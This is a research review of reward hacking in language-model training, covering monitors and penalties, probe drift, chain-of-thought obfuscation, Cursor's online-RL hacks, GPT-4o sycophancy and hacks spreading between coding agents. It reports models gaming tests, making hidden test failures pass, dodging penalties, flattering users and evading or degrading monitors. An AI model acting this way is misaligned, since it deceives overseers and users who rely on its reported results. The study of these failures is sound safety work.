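Under the standard probe, hacking earned much more reward than legitimate answers from the start, so the probe could have failed without any adaptation by the policy. Under the Qwen judge, the two earned almost the same reward, and even a small loss of recall would have increased the advantage of hacking. The average of the judge's accuracy on hacks and on legitimate answers is 81.9%, just below the 82.5% threshold. Its overall accuracy is higher, at 86%, because most answers in the test set were legitimate.

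These starting values did not predict how well the judges would do in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B started with almost the same values, but models trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

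Hacking is also more rewarding than honest work under the artificial monitor with 70% accuracy. That monitor probably did better than the real ones because they performed so badly. Among the artificial monitors, only the one with 90% accuracy made honest work the better choice.

The calculation leaves out factors that favour hacking. The algorithm compares answers to the same problem, so the incentive to hack depends on the model's solve rate on that problem, not its average solve rate. Under a 90% accurate monitor, hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time, and the average solve rate at the start of training was 20%. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier version of the study with 200-step runs, one of the three seeds trained with such a monitor ended in hacking.

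An answer can also combine overwriting the tests with a serious attempt at the problem. The labels underlying the artificial monitors count such an answer as a hack only if the attempt fails. With a 90% accurate monitor and a 35% solve rate, always doing both would earn about 1.64 points, more than the 1.25 for honest work alone. This habit can lead to hacking even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues used them to remove every hack from the training data, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. The remaining data included correct answers that also overwrote the tests, and training continued to reinforce them.

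### Stronger penalties and more pressure to adapt

A small penalty can fail to deter hacking even when the monitor catches every hack. At half the standard size, 1.5 points, a caught hack still earns 2 points, while honest work earns only 1.55 at a 35% solve rate. In the experiments, too, light or infrequent penalties didn't stop hacking at all, and the model learned to hack despite them rather than by evading the monitor. A larger penalty can make up for a weaker monitor. At twice the standard size, 6 points, honest work would earn about 0.97 points against 0.44 for hacking, even with the standard probe.

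But the larger the penalty, the more the policy gains by changing the monitor's input. Wong and colleagues measured this change for probes by running the same answers through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. A lower score in the trained model means training has changed the internal states the probe measures, which they call representation drift. With the standard penalty, scores fell by 0.24 on average. When the researchers varied the strength of the monitor's signal, a stronger signal was associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65) and, more weakly, with more drift (correlation 0.24 in magnitude).

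The model began with hacks that the probe already missed, and its internal states drifted only once hacking had become its main behaviour. A developer who examined only the finished model would find both the missed hacks and the drift, and could easily blame the wrong one. The drift was strongest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer, and absent at layers further away, so a probe elsewhere in the model might have remained useful as a check.

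According to Wong and colleagues, earlier studies had found such shifts when a probe supplied most of the reward or when training adjusted the model's weights directly against the probe. In their study, an ordinary penalty was enough to produce the shifts, although the policy received only a lower score from the probe.

Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach 6 points, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no serious attempt at the problem. These answers avoided the penalty but earned almost no reward. The researchers count this as hacking the monitor, which is reasonable, since a developer who checked only how often the model overwrote tests would consider such a run a success.

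Screening applied less pressure. Screening with the probe caused no drift, but the model could still learn the hacks that the probe missed from the start. Screening with the judge worked no better than a penalty.

### Losing a monitor without any hacking

A monitor can become worse at detecting hacks in a run where the model never hacks. In one run with the lower probe threshold, the probe initially wrongly flagged about 60% of the model's answers. Over 400 steps, that share fell almost to zero, so honest answers no longer incurred a penalty. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored hacks, its recall had also fallen, from 89% to 48%.

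The internal states behind the false alarms probably overlapped with those that reveal real hacks, so rewarding the model for suppressing the first also weakened the second. If the model had encountered a loophole later, the probe might have missed about half of its hacks. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that a mitigation should not be judged only by how much hacking it allows.

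A probe trained on examples of this loophole had the same problem. It suppressed hacking in runs with new random seeds, but its scores drifted by 0.32, more than the general probe's. In *Steering RL Training*, a similar probe prevented hacking in all three runs and did better than an artificial monitor with 90% accuracy, even though its own accuracy during training was 80%.

Those runs contained hardly any hacks, so the probe's 80% accuracy mostly means that it flagged about a fifth of the honest answers. If its recall was as high as the later version's 92%, the gap between recall and false positive rate was about 72 points, enough for honest work to earn more reward than hacking at a 35% solve rate. A monitor trained on the right hack can therefore outperform one with random errors, at least while its recall stays high, even though random errors were found to be less harmful than systematic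 ones.

### Easier and harder problems

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training problems. They used three sets of the same size, on which the untrained model succeeded in 20%, 38% and 49% of attempts. By the formula above, these success rates require monitors with 90%, 81% and 75.5% accuracy. Runs on easier problems ended in hacking less often, with and without a monitor. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set.

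The formula can't explain the results of training without a monitor. Hacking then always earns 3.5 points, and honest work earns less unless the model solves everything, yet four of ten runs on the easiest set did not settle into hacking. Extending training to 800 steps made little difference.

The likely reason is that the algorithm compares answers within a group. If half the answers to a problem are correct and earn 3.5 points, an occasional hack with the same score barely stands out. If no other answer passes, a single hack gets all the credit. Hard problems therefore make the first hacks more influential and require a more accurate monitor. Developers can't avoid hard problems altogether, because a model trained with this kind of algorithm learns nothing from problems it always solves.

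### A detector against deliberate evasion

Akter and colleagues tested adaptation by fine-tuning models with a description of their stress test, which compares the effects of format and content on a score. They told the models to keep gaming the judge without triggering the test. They then repeated this against a layered defence that combined their full ensemble of detectors with a judge hardened against manipulation.

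| Detector and condition | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test, no evasion | 74.2% | 78.6% | 5.1% |
| Stress test, evasion | 65.9% | 68.7% | 12.3% |
| Layered defence, evasion | 78.1% | 74.3% | 6.8% |

Evasion weakened the monitor more than the drop in precision suggests. The figures in the table imply that about 16% of outputs were gaming in the test without evasion and 26% in the test with it, and a higher share of gaming raises precision. If the share had stayed at 16%, precision would have fallen to about 51%, so roughly half of all flags would have been false alarms.

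The 78.1% comes from a stronger system than the original, although Akter and colleagues describe it as a recovery. The closest comparison without evasion is the stress test with a hardened judge, which had 78.9% precision and 79.1% recall. By that comparison, evasion lowered the layered defence's precision by less than one point and its recall by about five. The researchers attribute this resilience to the detectors having different weaknesses.

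Akter and colleagues' result is more encouraging than Wong and colleagues', but the tests are not equally demanding. Akter and colleagues do not say how long they trained the evasive models or whether the detectors' verdicts were part of the reward. Training a model for hundreds of steps to exploit a detector's actual mistakes is a harder test of the detector than giving the model a description of it.

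A separate check tested whether a detector using one judge could still catch gaming learned against another. Precision was 71.2% when models had learned to game GPT-4 and the detector used a Llama judge, and 72.8% with the judges swapped. This small change fits with the earlier finding that the stress test transfers well, but these models had learned to please a judge rather than to escape a detector.

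### Penalties on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, can reveal more than its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the chain of thought, like the model's internal states, may contain information that training explicitly discourages in outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

The advantage of monitoring a model's reasoning depends on whether training scores that reasoning. If training scores only the final answer, it shapes the reasoning indirectly, and the model gains little by leaving out a plan to hack. If a grader penalises the plan, the model can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking without writing the plan down. Either change increases its reward, but the developer wants only the first.

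According to Wong and colleagues' summary of *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), penalising hacks that a monitor detects in the reasoning can fail to suppress them and lead to obfuscated reasoning. This is worse than an ineffective penalty, because the hacks continue and the developer has lost a way of finding them.

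Training with a monitor that reads only outputs may still lead a model to obscure its reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Drori and colleagues, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, as evidence. The same model produces the reasoning and the output, so when training changes one, the other can change too.

OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but the company disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) that it had done so by mistake in some of its training. According to OpenAI, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. The graders were language models that read records of a model's work and produced scores that fed into that model's reward.

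Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. A policy of keeping chains of thought out of the reward function therefore protects them only if the company can check that its training software implements the policy.

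These accidents provide some evidence about large models. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how useful the reasoning was to monitors, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. But a grader that can see the reasoning does not necessarily penalise signs of hacking in it, so the pressure to hide them may have been much weaker than in an experiment designed to create that pressure. OpenAI expects the reasoning to become less useful for monitoring under enough pressure and has kept its policy.

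### From a small model to large ones

The percentages that Wong and colleagues report come from one small model trained without written reasoning, so they can't be used to forecast the results of a company's training runs. Probes may also be harder to train for larger models. The selection process is easier to generalise, because it requires only a monitor with systematic errors and a reward that depends on the monitor's output. Baker and colleagues found adaptation in one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which suggests that it is not confined to small models.

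The small-model result is more worrying because the judge, Qwen3 235B, has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the model that learned to get past it. A policy therefore doesn't need to be more capable than its monitor to adapt to it, and a company training its largest model is unlikely to have a monitor 60 times larger. However, the judge had to give a single score without reasoning, and a company could use a more thorough procedure. The more capable judges had smaller losses, which suggests that this would help, but every judge scored the same small policy, so the experiment cannot show what happens when both policy and judge become more capable.

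Greater capability also changes the incentive to hack. If a larger model solves 80% of a set of problems that the small one solves 35% of, the break-even accuracy falls from 82.5% to 60%. But developers usually respond to such progress by setting harder problems. At a 10% solve rate, the break-even accuracy is 95% for a model of any size with the same rewards.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to reduce monitorability much, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. This is good evidence that reasoning remains useful for monitoring after ordinary training. It is weaker evidence about training against a monitor, because OpenAI tries not to give graders access to the reasoning.

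Large reasoning models also struggle to control their chains of thought, according to another study by OpenAI. This lowers the risk that a model will deliberately hide a plan because it knows somebody is watching. It offers less reassurance about adaptation in training, which doesn't require a model to control its reasoning on demand. If some hacks happen to have less revealing reasoning and so escape a penalty, training can make them more common.

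## When training continues on users' feedback

A company can keep training its model after release, with users' reactions instead of a judge's scores. It logs how people use the product, converts the logs into rewards, updates the model's weights and releases the new version, then repeats the process with logs from that version. A model can exploit each of these steps. If the logs leave out some failures, training never penalises them. If silence counts as approval, a hack that nobody notices scores well. And if the test before release measures the same thing as the reward, a model that has learned to exploit the reward will pass it.

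### Rewards from accepted suggestions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains two of its models this way. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

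0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. The reward in actual use also accounts for a suggestion's size. Otherwise a closing bracket would earn as much as a finished function.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The acceptance rate rose because the model showed fewer unwanted suggestions, as intended.

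The learning algorithm needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor must release each version to users before it can compute the next update. For Tab, a round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The company therefore never has a finished model that it can test at length before deployment.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns them into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

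Cursor trains on real sessions mainly because simulations reproduce a programmer's computer much better than they reproduce the programmer. Models can also exploit the fact that an environment is simulated. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and tries tricks in the fake one to get more reward. Training on real work removes that difference between training and use.

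In A/B tests, which compare users given different versions, the method improved Composer 1.5 on three measures. Agents' edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. According to Daily Dose of DS, the rewards depend on signals such as whether users keep an edit or send a dissatisfied follow-up. If so, the first two results mostly confirm that training improved the proxies it was rewarded for.

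The post also describes two reward hacks. The first exploited the way Cursor collected data. Composer issues tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, and the model came to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Discarding a training example protects the behaviour in it from being penalised. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time and earns 1 point for success and −1 for failure. Valid attempts then average −0.6 points, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls are discarded and never lose points, so their share grows. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. It doesn't explain in its post how it noticed the problem. Removing flagged hacks from the training data carries a similar risk, because training never penalises the removed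 hacks.

The second hack exploited the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking more of them a disadvantage, and without intervention the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate was stable.

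Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing earns 0. This works as Cursor intends for Tab, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug loses something when it replies with a question. This hack might even have improved the results on the A/B measures. If Cursor counts persistence as a share of the edits made, a model that edits only when it is safe will score higher.

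### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of training than in a simulation, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, whereas users are less forgiving because they have work to finish, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition Cursor itself states. Both of Cursor's hacks arose because the reward didn't. Users who received broken tool calls were probably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. In the second case, the reward was supposed to reflect users' judgments but had been encouraging the hack, which Cursor's staff found by monitoring the rate of edits.

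Users also notice some hacks much more easily than others. An agent that stops editing is obvious. But Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, probably too soon to discover that a patch works only on the tested inputs. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was probably just as hard for users to spot. Training on human feedback also made wrong answers more convincing without making answers more correct in a study by Wen and colleagues (2025), according to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026).

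Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a complete result. This should expose some hacks that a quick look at one edit would miss. But longer tasks also make it harder to tell which of an agent's many actions earned the reward. Cursor reports that this problem was already growing when it trained the later Composer 2.5, whose attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

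All of this comes from a company's post about its own product. The company found and fixed both hacks, and the post could not include any that its monitoring missed. The post is good evidence that reward hacking occurs in a product that learns from its users, but it can't show what share of such hacks users reveal.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

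OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, safe and well liked, among other things. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

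Individually harmless changes can add up to a reward for flattery. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point under the primary signal, and each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.4 points. Flattery still loses 0.6 points with any one change and 0.2 with any two. With all three it gains 0.2, so training begins to encourage it, and testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

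Before the release, OpenAI ran the update through its usual checks:

- Offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although the company had research under way on related problems.
- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
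- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and patterns of use. Because OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings, the tests were a poor check on what the model had learned from them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People who enjoy a flattering answer may still be worse off after a month of such answers.

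The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This partly supports Cursor's argument, because wide use did expose the problem within days. But people at OpenAI had to interpret what they saw, because the automatic signal from users had helped cause the sycophancy, and more training on it would probably have made things worse. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and will give more weight to hands-on testing. A company that releases a new version every five hours would struggle to check each one that carefully.

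### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Users also adjust to a model, so the data for each update partly reflect the previous version. For example, if an assistant asks many questions, programmers may start writing longer instructions, and the next version will learn from those. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

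Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z. In ordinary machine learning the distribution is fixed. Here, each round of retraining chooses the model with the lowest average loss on data that the previous model helped to produce:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

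Deploying θₜ₊₁ then changes the data again, so the next round of retraining has a different target. A model is a stable point if it has the lowest possible loss on the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the bias is 0.2 without a forecast, and a forecast adds a fifth of its own value to the bias. The first model learns 0.2, and releasing it raises the bias to 0.24. The next model learns 0.24, which raises the bias to 0.248. The forecasts approach the stable point, 0.25, and the gap shrinks by a factor of five each round.

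Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model: moving the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. The curvature γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around the best model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

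εβ/γ < 1.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining converges to that point if users react mildly to a new version, but may never do so if they react strongly.

In an extreme case, there is no stable point. Suppose a model must predict a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A hack monitor could get into a similar cycle. If a policy has two exploits and always uses the one the current monitor misses, a developer who retrains the monitor only on last month's hacks will always get a monitor that misses the exploit the policy uses next.

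Keeping the old data when retraining helps the model settle. In the example with the number, a model that starts at 0 and is refitted each time to all outcomes so far predicts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, ever closer to one half. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A random mixture of the successive versions from such a method is approximately stable, however people respond to them, whereas a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another option, which is to add a penalty that prevents large jumps between versions.

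A stable model can still be a bad one. In the coin example, a forecast of about 0.33 has a lower loss than the stable 0.25, because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss, once each model's effect on the data is counted. The loss is also only a proxy. If a flattering assistant attracts users who reward flattery, retraining on their ratings may converge to a flattering model, which would be stable by this definition.

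The theory explains why retraining can fail to keep up, but it can't yet predict whether this will happen with a given product. The convergence condition assumes a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks don't have. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI reports how strongly users respond to a new version, so outsiders can't estimate ε. The basic theory also assumes the same model always produces the same data, but users remember earlier versions. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of releases, and to several models whose data depend on one another.

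### Hacks that pass from one agent to another

Coding agents influence one another in this way because they read each other's code. Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Duke University, tested whether an agent that has learned to hack can pass the habit on to agents that have not.

They began by creating the hacking agents, training small open models on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat a Python testing tool, and then on hard programming problems with tests that these tricks could defeat. They used two of the models as sources. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file that made the tool report failed tests as passed. Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the program with a success code before the tests could record a failure.

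Fourteen other models then each tried 163 new problems in three runs. Before starting, each model saw 3, 5 or 10 of a source's answers to other problems, described as its team's solutions that had passed the tests. The models' weights stayed fixed. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter evaluation. The researchers inspected 400 submissions labelled as hacks and confirmed that all of them were hacks.

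The first three columns of figures give the share of first submissions that were hacks. The last column gives the share of initially failed problems on which targets hacked when they could revise their code.

| Target model | 3 configuration-file examples | 10 configuration-file examples | 10 early-exit examples | After failure, 10 configuration-file examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
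| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Some much stronger models copied the hacks of a 14-billion-parameter model. Hacks using configuration files spread more easily than early exits, probably because the files look like ordinary test setup that a team would reuse. Some target models may have copied them without recognising a hack. When the source models had gone through only one of the two training stages, and so rarely hacked, the rates were at most 2.1%.

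A model that rarely hacked in one setup could hack often in another. GPT-5.5 almost never hacked at first but later hacked on a quarter of the problems it had initially failed. Llama-3.3-70B ignored hacks in code but hacked on 40.9% of problems when the Qwen source wrote plans for it and revised them after each failure. With a clean planner, the rate was zero.

The habit can also outlast its source. The researchers built chains of six agents in which only the first saw the source's work and each later one saw answers from the agent before it. For small shares of hacks, they show that each step multiplies the share by roughly

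R = kθ₁/u₀,

where k is the number of examples, θ₁ is the chance that an agent hacks after seeing exactly one hack, and u₀ is its chance of passing the tests when it has seen none. With five examples and θ₁ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 if the agent passes 80% of the time, and the hack dies out. If it passes only 30% of the time, R is about 1.7 and the hack spreads, because there are fewer honest answers to dilute it.

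On problems that were hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacks came with comments justifying them, and below 1 when they didn't. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. After six steps, the resulting code led Qwen3-235B to hack in 87.1% of submissions, compared with 15.6% for the original early-exit examples.

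These results make testing one agent alone less reassuring. Hu and colleagues did not test agents trained with penalties or other mitigations against hacking. But when they checked Gemini 3.1 Pro with only honest examples, they saw no hacks, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions would have found nothing to fix. Replacing a hacking agent may not be enough, since its code stays in the project and in any memory the agents share. A company that rewards edits for staying in a codebase could be rewarding edits that later agents copy.

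Other parts of a system can give a hacking agent more influence. When models were tested at assigning each task to one of four agents, several chose the hacking agent more often than an otherwise identical clean one. The hacking agent's record of passed tests made it look reliable. This selection favoured hacking much as training would, although no weights changed.

The researchers designed the experiment to make transmission possible, so its rates are not estimates for real products. They taught the sources about the tricks, left the tests vulnerable to them, and told the targets that the examples had passed. They also mentioned in the instructions that the testing tool would automatically load any extra files. A project with properly isolated tests would block all three tricks in the study.

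Hu and colleagues also calculated how selective a reviewer must be to stop the spread. If the reviewer accepts hacks with probability a_H and other passing submissions with probability a_N, the growth factor becomes R × a_H/a_N. At R = 3.40, the reviewer must accept hacks less than about 29% as often as other passing submissions. Every model they tried as a reviewer reduced the number of hacks delivered, but even those that let almost none through rejected some genuine solutions.

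## What false positives cost

A single false positive may only mean repeating a command or losing a few minutes of somebody's time. But legitimate attempts usually far outnumber hacks, so even a monitor with a low false positive rate can raise many more false alarms than real ones.

### Why alarms become unreliable when hacks are rare

Let r be a monitor's recall, f its false positive rate and b the base rate of hacks. Out of all attempts, the monitor correctly flags a share rb and wrongly flags a share f(1 − b). Its precision is therefore

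rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Shihab and colleagues' detectors had a recall of 81.7% and a false positive rate of about 6.1%. The table shows the detectors' results per 10,000 attempts if both rates stay the same while hacks become rarer.

| Base rate | Hacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 479 | 78% |
| 9.7% | 792 | 550 | 59% |
| 1% | 82 | 603 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 609 | 1.3% |

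The 9.7% is roughly the hack rate that would remain after the researchers' combined mitigation. So when a mitigation makes hacking rare, its flags become less reliable, because fewer of them are real hacks while false alarms remain.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.8% at a base rate of 1%, and about 0.08% at a base rate of 0.1%. Shihab and colleagues' stricter threshold lowers recall to 65–70% and implies a false positive rate of 2–3%. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold would raise precision from 12% to only about 21%.

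Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only one record in 50,000 belongs to a break-in. If a detector catches all of these records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real, but that share falls to about 2% if it wrongly flags one in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system much more than the detection rate does.

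He assumed these numbers rather than measuring them, and many tests of reward hacking have far higher base rates. But hacks in ordinary use can be nearly as rare as his break-ins. OpenAI found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. If a monitor for this hack had the same recall and false positive rate as Shihab and colleagues' detectors, about one flag in 200 would be correct.

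### When a flag is worth acting on

A monitor with low precision can still be useful if false alarms are cheap and misses are expensive. Let q be the probability that an attempt is a hack, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the attempt has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of qC_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

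Suppose a coding assistant's monitor suspects that a patch only works on the tested inputs. If a missed hack costs $20 in later debugging and asking the assistant to try again costs $1, a retry is worthwhile when the probability of a hack is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the assistant instead stops and waits for the programmer, a false alarm might cost $30, which raises the threshold to 60%. With the detectors in the table and a base rate of 1%, a flagged patch has a 12% probability of being a hack, which justifies a retry but not a stop. At a base rate of 0.1%, a flag wouldn't justify even a retry.

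Suppose an agent in an automated payment system earns reward for each invoice it clears, and learns to mark missing deliveries as received. Holding a payment until a person has checked it costs $25, and the company can't recover money that it pays by mistake. Holding a payment is then worthwhile if the chance of a hack is above 33% for a $50 invoice, or above 0.5% for a $5,000 invoice. If 1% of payments are hacks, the company should hold flagged payments above about $185 and pay smaller ones without a check. Unflagged payments still have a 0.2% chance of being hacks, so a person should check any invoice above about $12,700, even if the monitor doesn't flag it.

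Shihab and colleagues also recommend setting the threshold by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from misses. They suggest fewer false alarms for autonomous systems and higher recall for detecting financial fraud. The payment example shows that one threshold for a whole industry can be too crude, because the harm from a miss varies between decisions.

Some users already weigh these trade-offs informally. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he lets an automatic system approve most of his coding agent's actions, but checks every action himself when the agent works on production infrastructure, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

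The rule has two weaknesses. It needs a realistic value of q, which changes with the base rate. It also treats every decision as separate, but repeated false alarms can change how people respond to later alarms, and in training they change the model.

### Penalties on honest solutions

A false positive in training lowers the reward for a legitimate answer. If this happens often enough, a model can learn to stop answering.

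Jiang and colleagues saw this when they used detectors as penalties while training Qwen3-8B on programming problems. A solution earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus ten times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. An honest solution that passed the tests but had a detector score of 0.2 earned −1 point, less than an empty file with a detector score near zero.

They compared two detectors: the truthfulness probe described earlier and HACKTRACE, which reads the states the model computes anyway while writing code. The table gives results as shares of all attempts on problems outside the training set, averaged over ten pairs of runs.

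| Training step | Probe: honest passes | Probe: empty answers | HACKTRACE: honest passes | HACKTRACE: empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 18.5% | 41% | 24.3% | 26% |
| 240 | 7.2% | 74% | 26.7% | 17% |
| 360 | 2.2% | 90% | 21.8% | 21% |

Successful cheating was at or near zero under both penalties, so a developer who tracked only the hack rate would have judged the penalties equally good. Individual runs varied widely, and one of the HACKTRACE runs also produced almost only empty files.

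Jiang and colleagues think the probe's penalty on honest code came to exceed the reward for passing. Poor labels seem to have been largely responsible. The researchers had trained the probe on early labels that marked about a quarter of the shortcuts as honest. When they trained the same kind of probe on complete labels, honest passes averaged 26.2% over steps 260 to 360, compared with 6.2% for the original probe. Cheating stayed below 1% of passing solutions with both probes.

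Weakening the penalty also helped, up to a point. With a multiplier of 2 instead of 10, the original probe kept the honest pass rate at 16.8% over the same steps, and cheating remained below 1%. But with a multiplier of 0.5, on a problem set that included some tests no honest solution could pass, more than half of the passing solutions were hacks after 120 steps. Ignoring scores below 0.5, which spares most honest code, kept the honest pass rate at 17.1% late in training, but cheating rose to 5.2% of passing solutions.

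A false positive rate measured before training may underestimate the rate on solutions the model writes later. One simple detector, which looks for test data copied into the code, scored 7% of honest attempts in the stored test set above 0.5, compared with 17% of honest solutions from later training runs. For a larger version with 22 features, the share rose from 3% to 9%. The comparison isn't exact, because the later group contains only solutions that passed the visible tests.

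Even so, the model kept producing honest solutions in 33.3% of attempts when Jiang and colleagues used the larger version as a penalty. It may have learned to write honest code that the detector did not flag.

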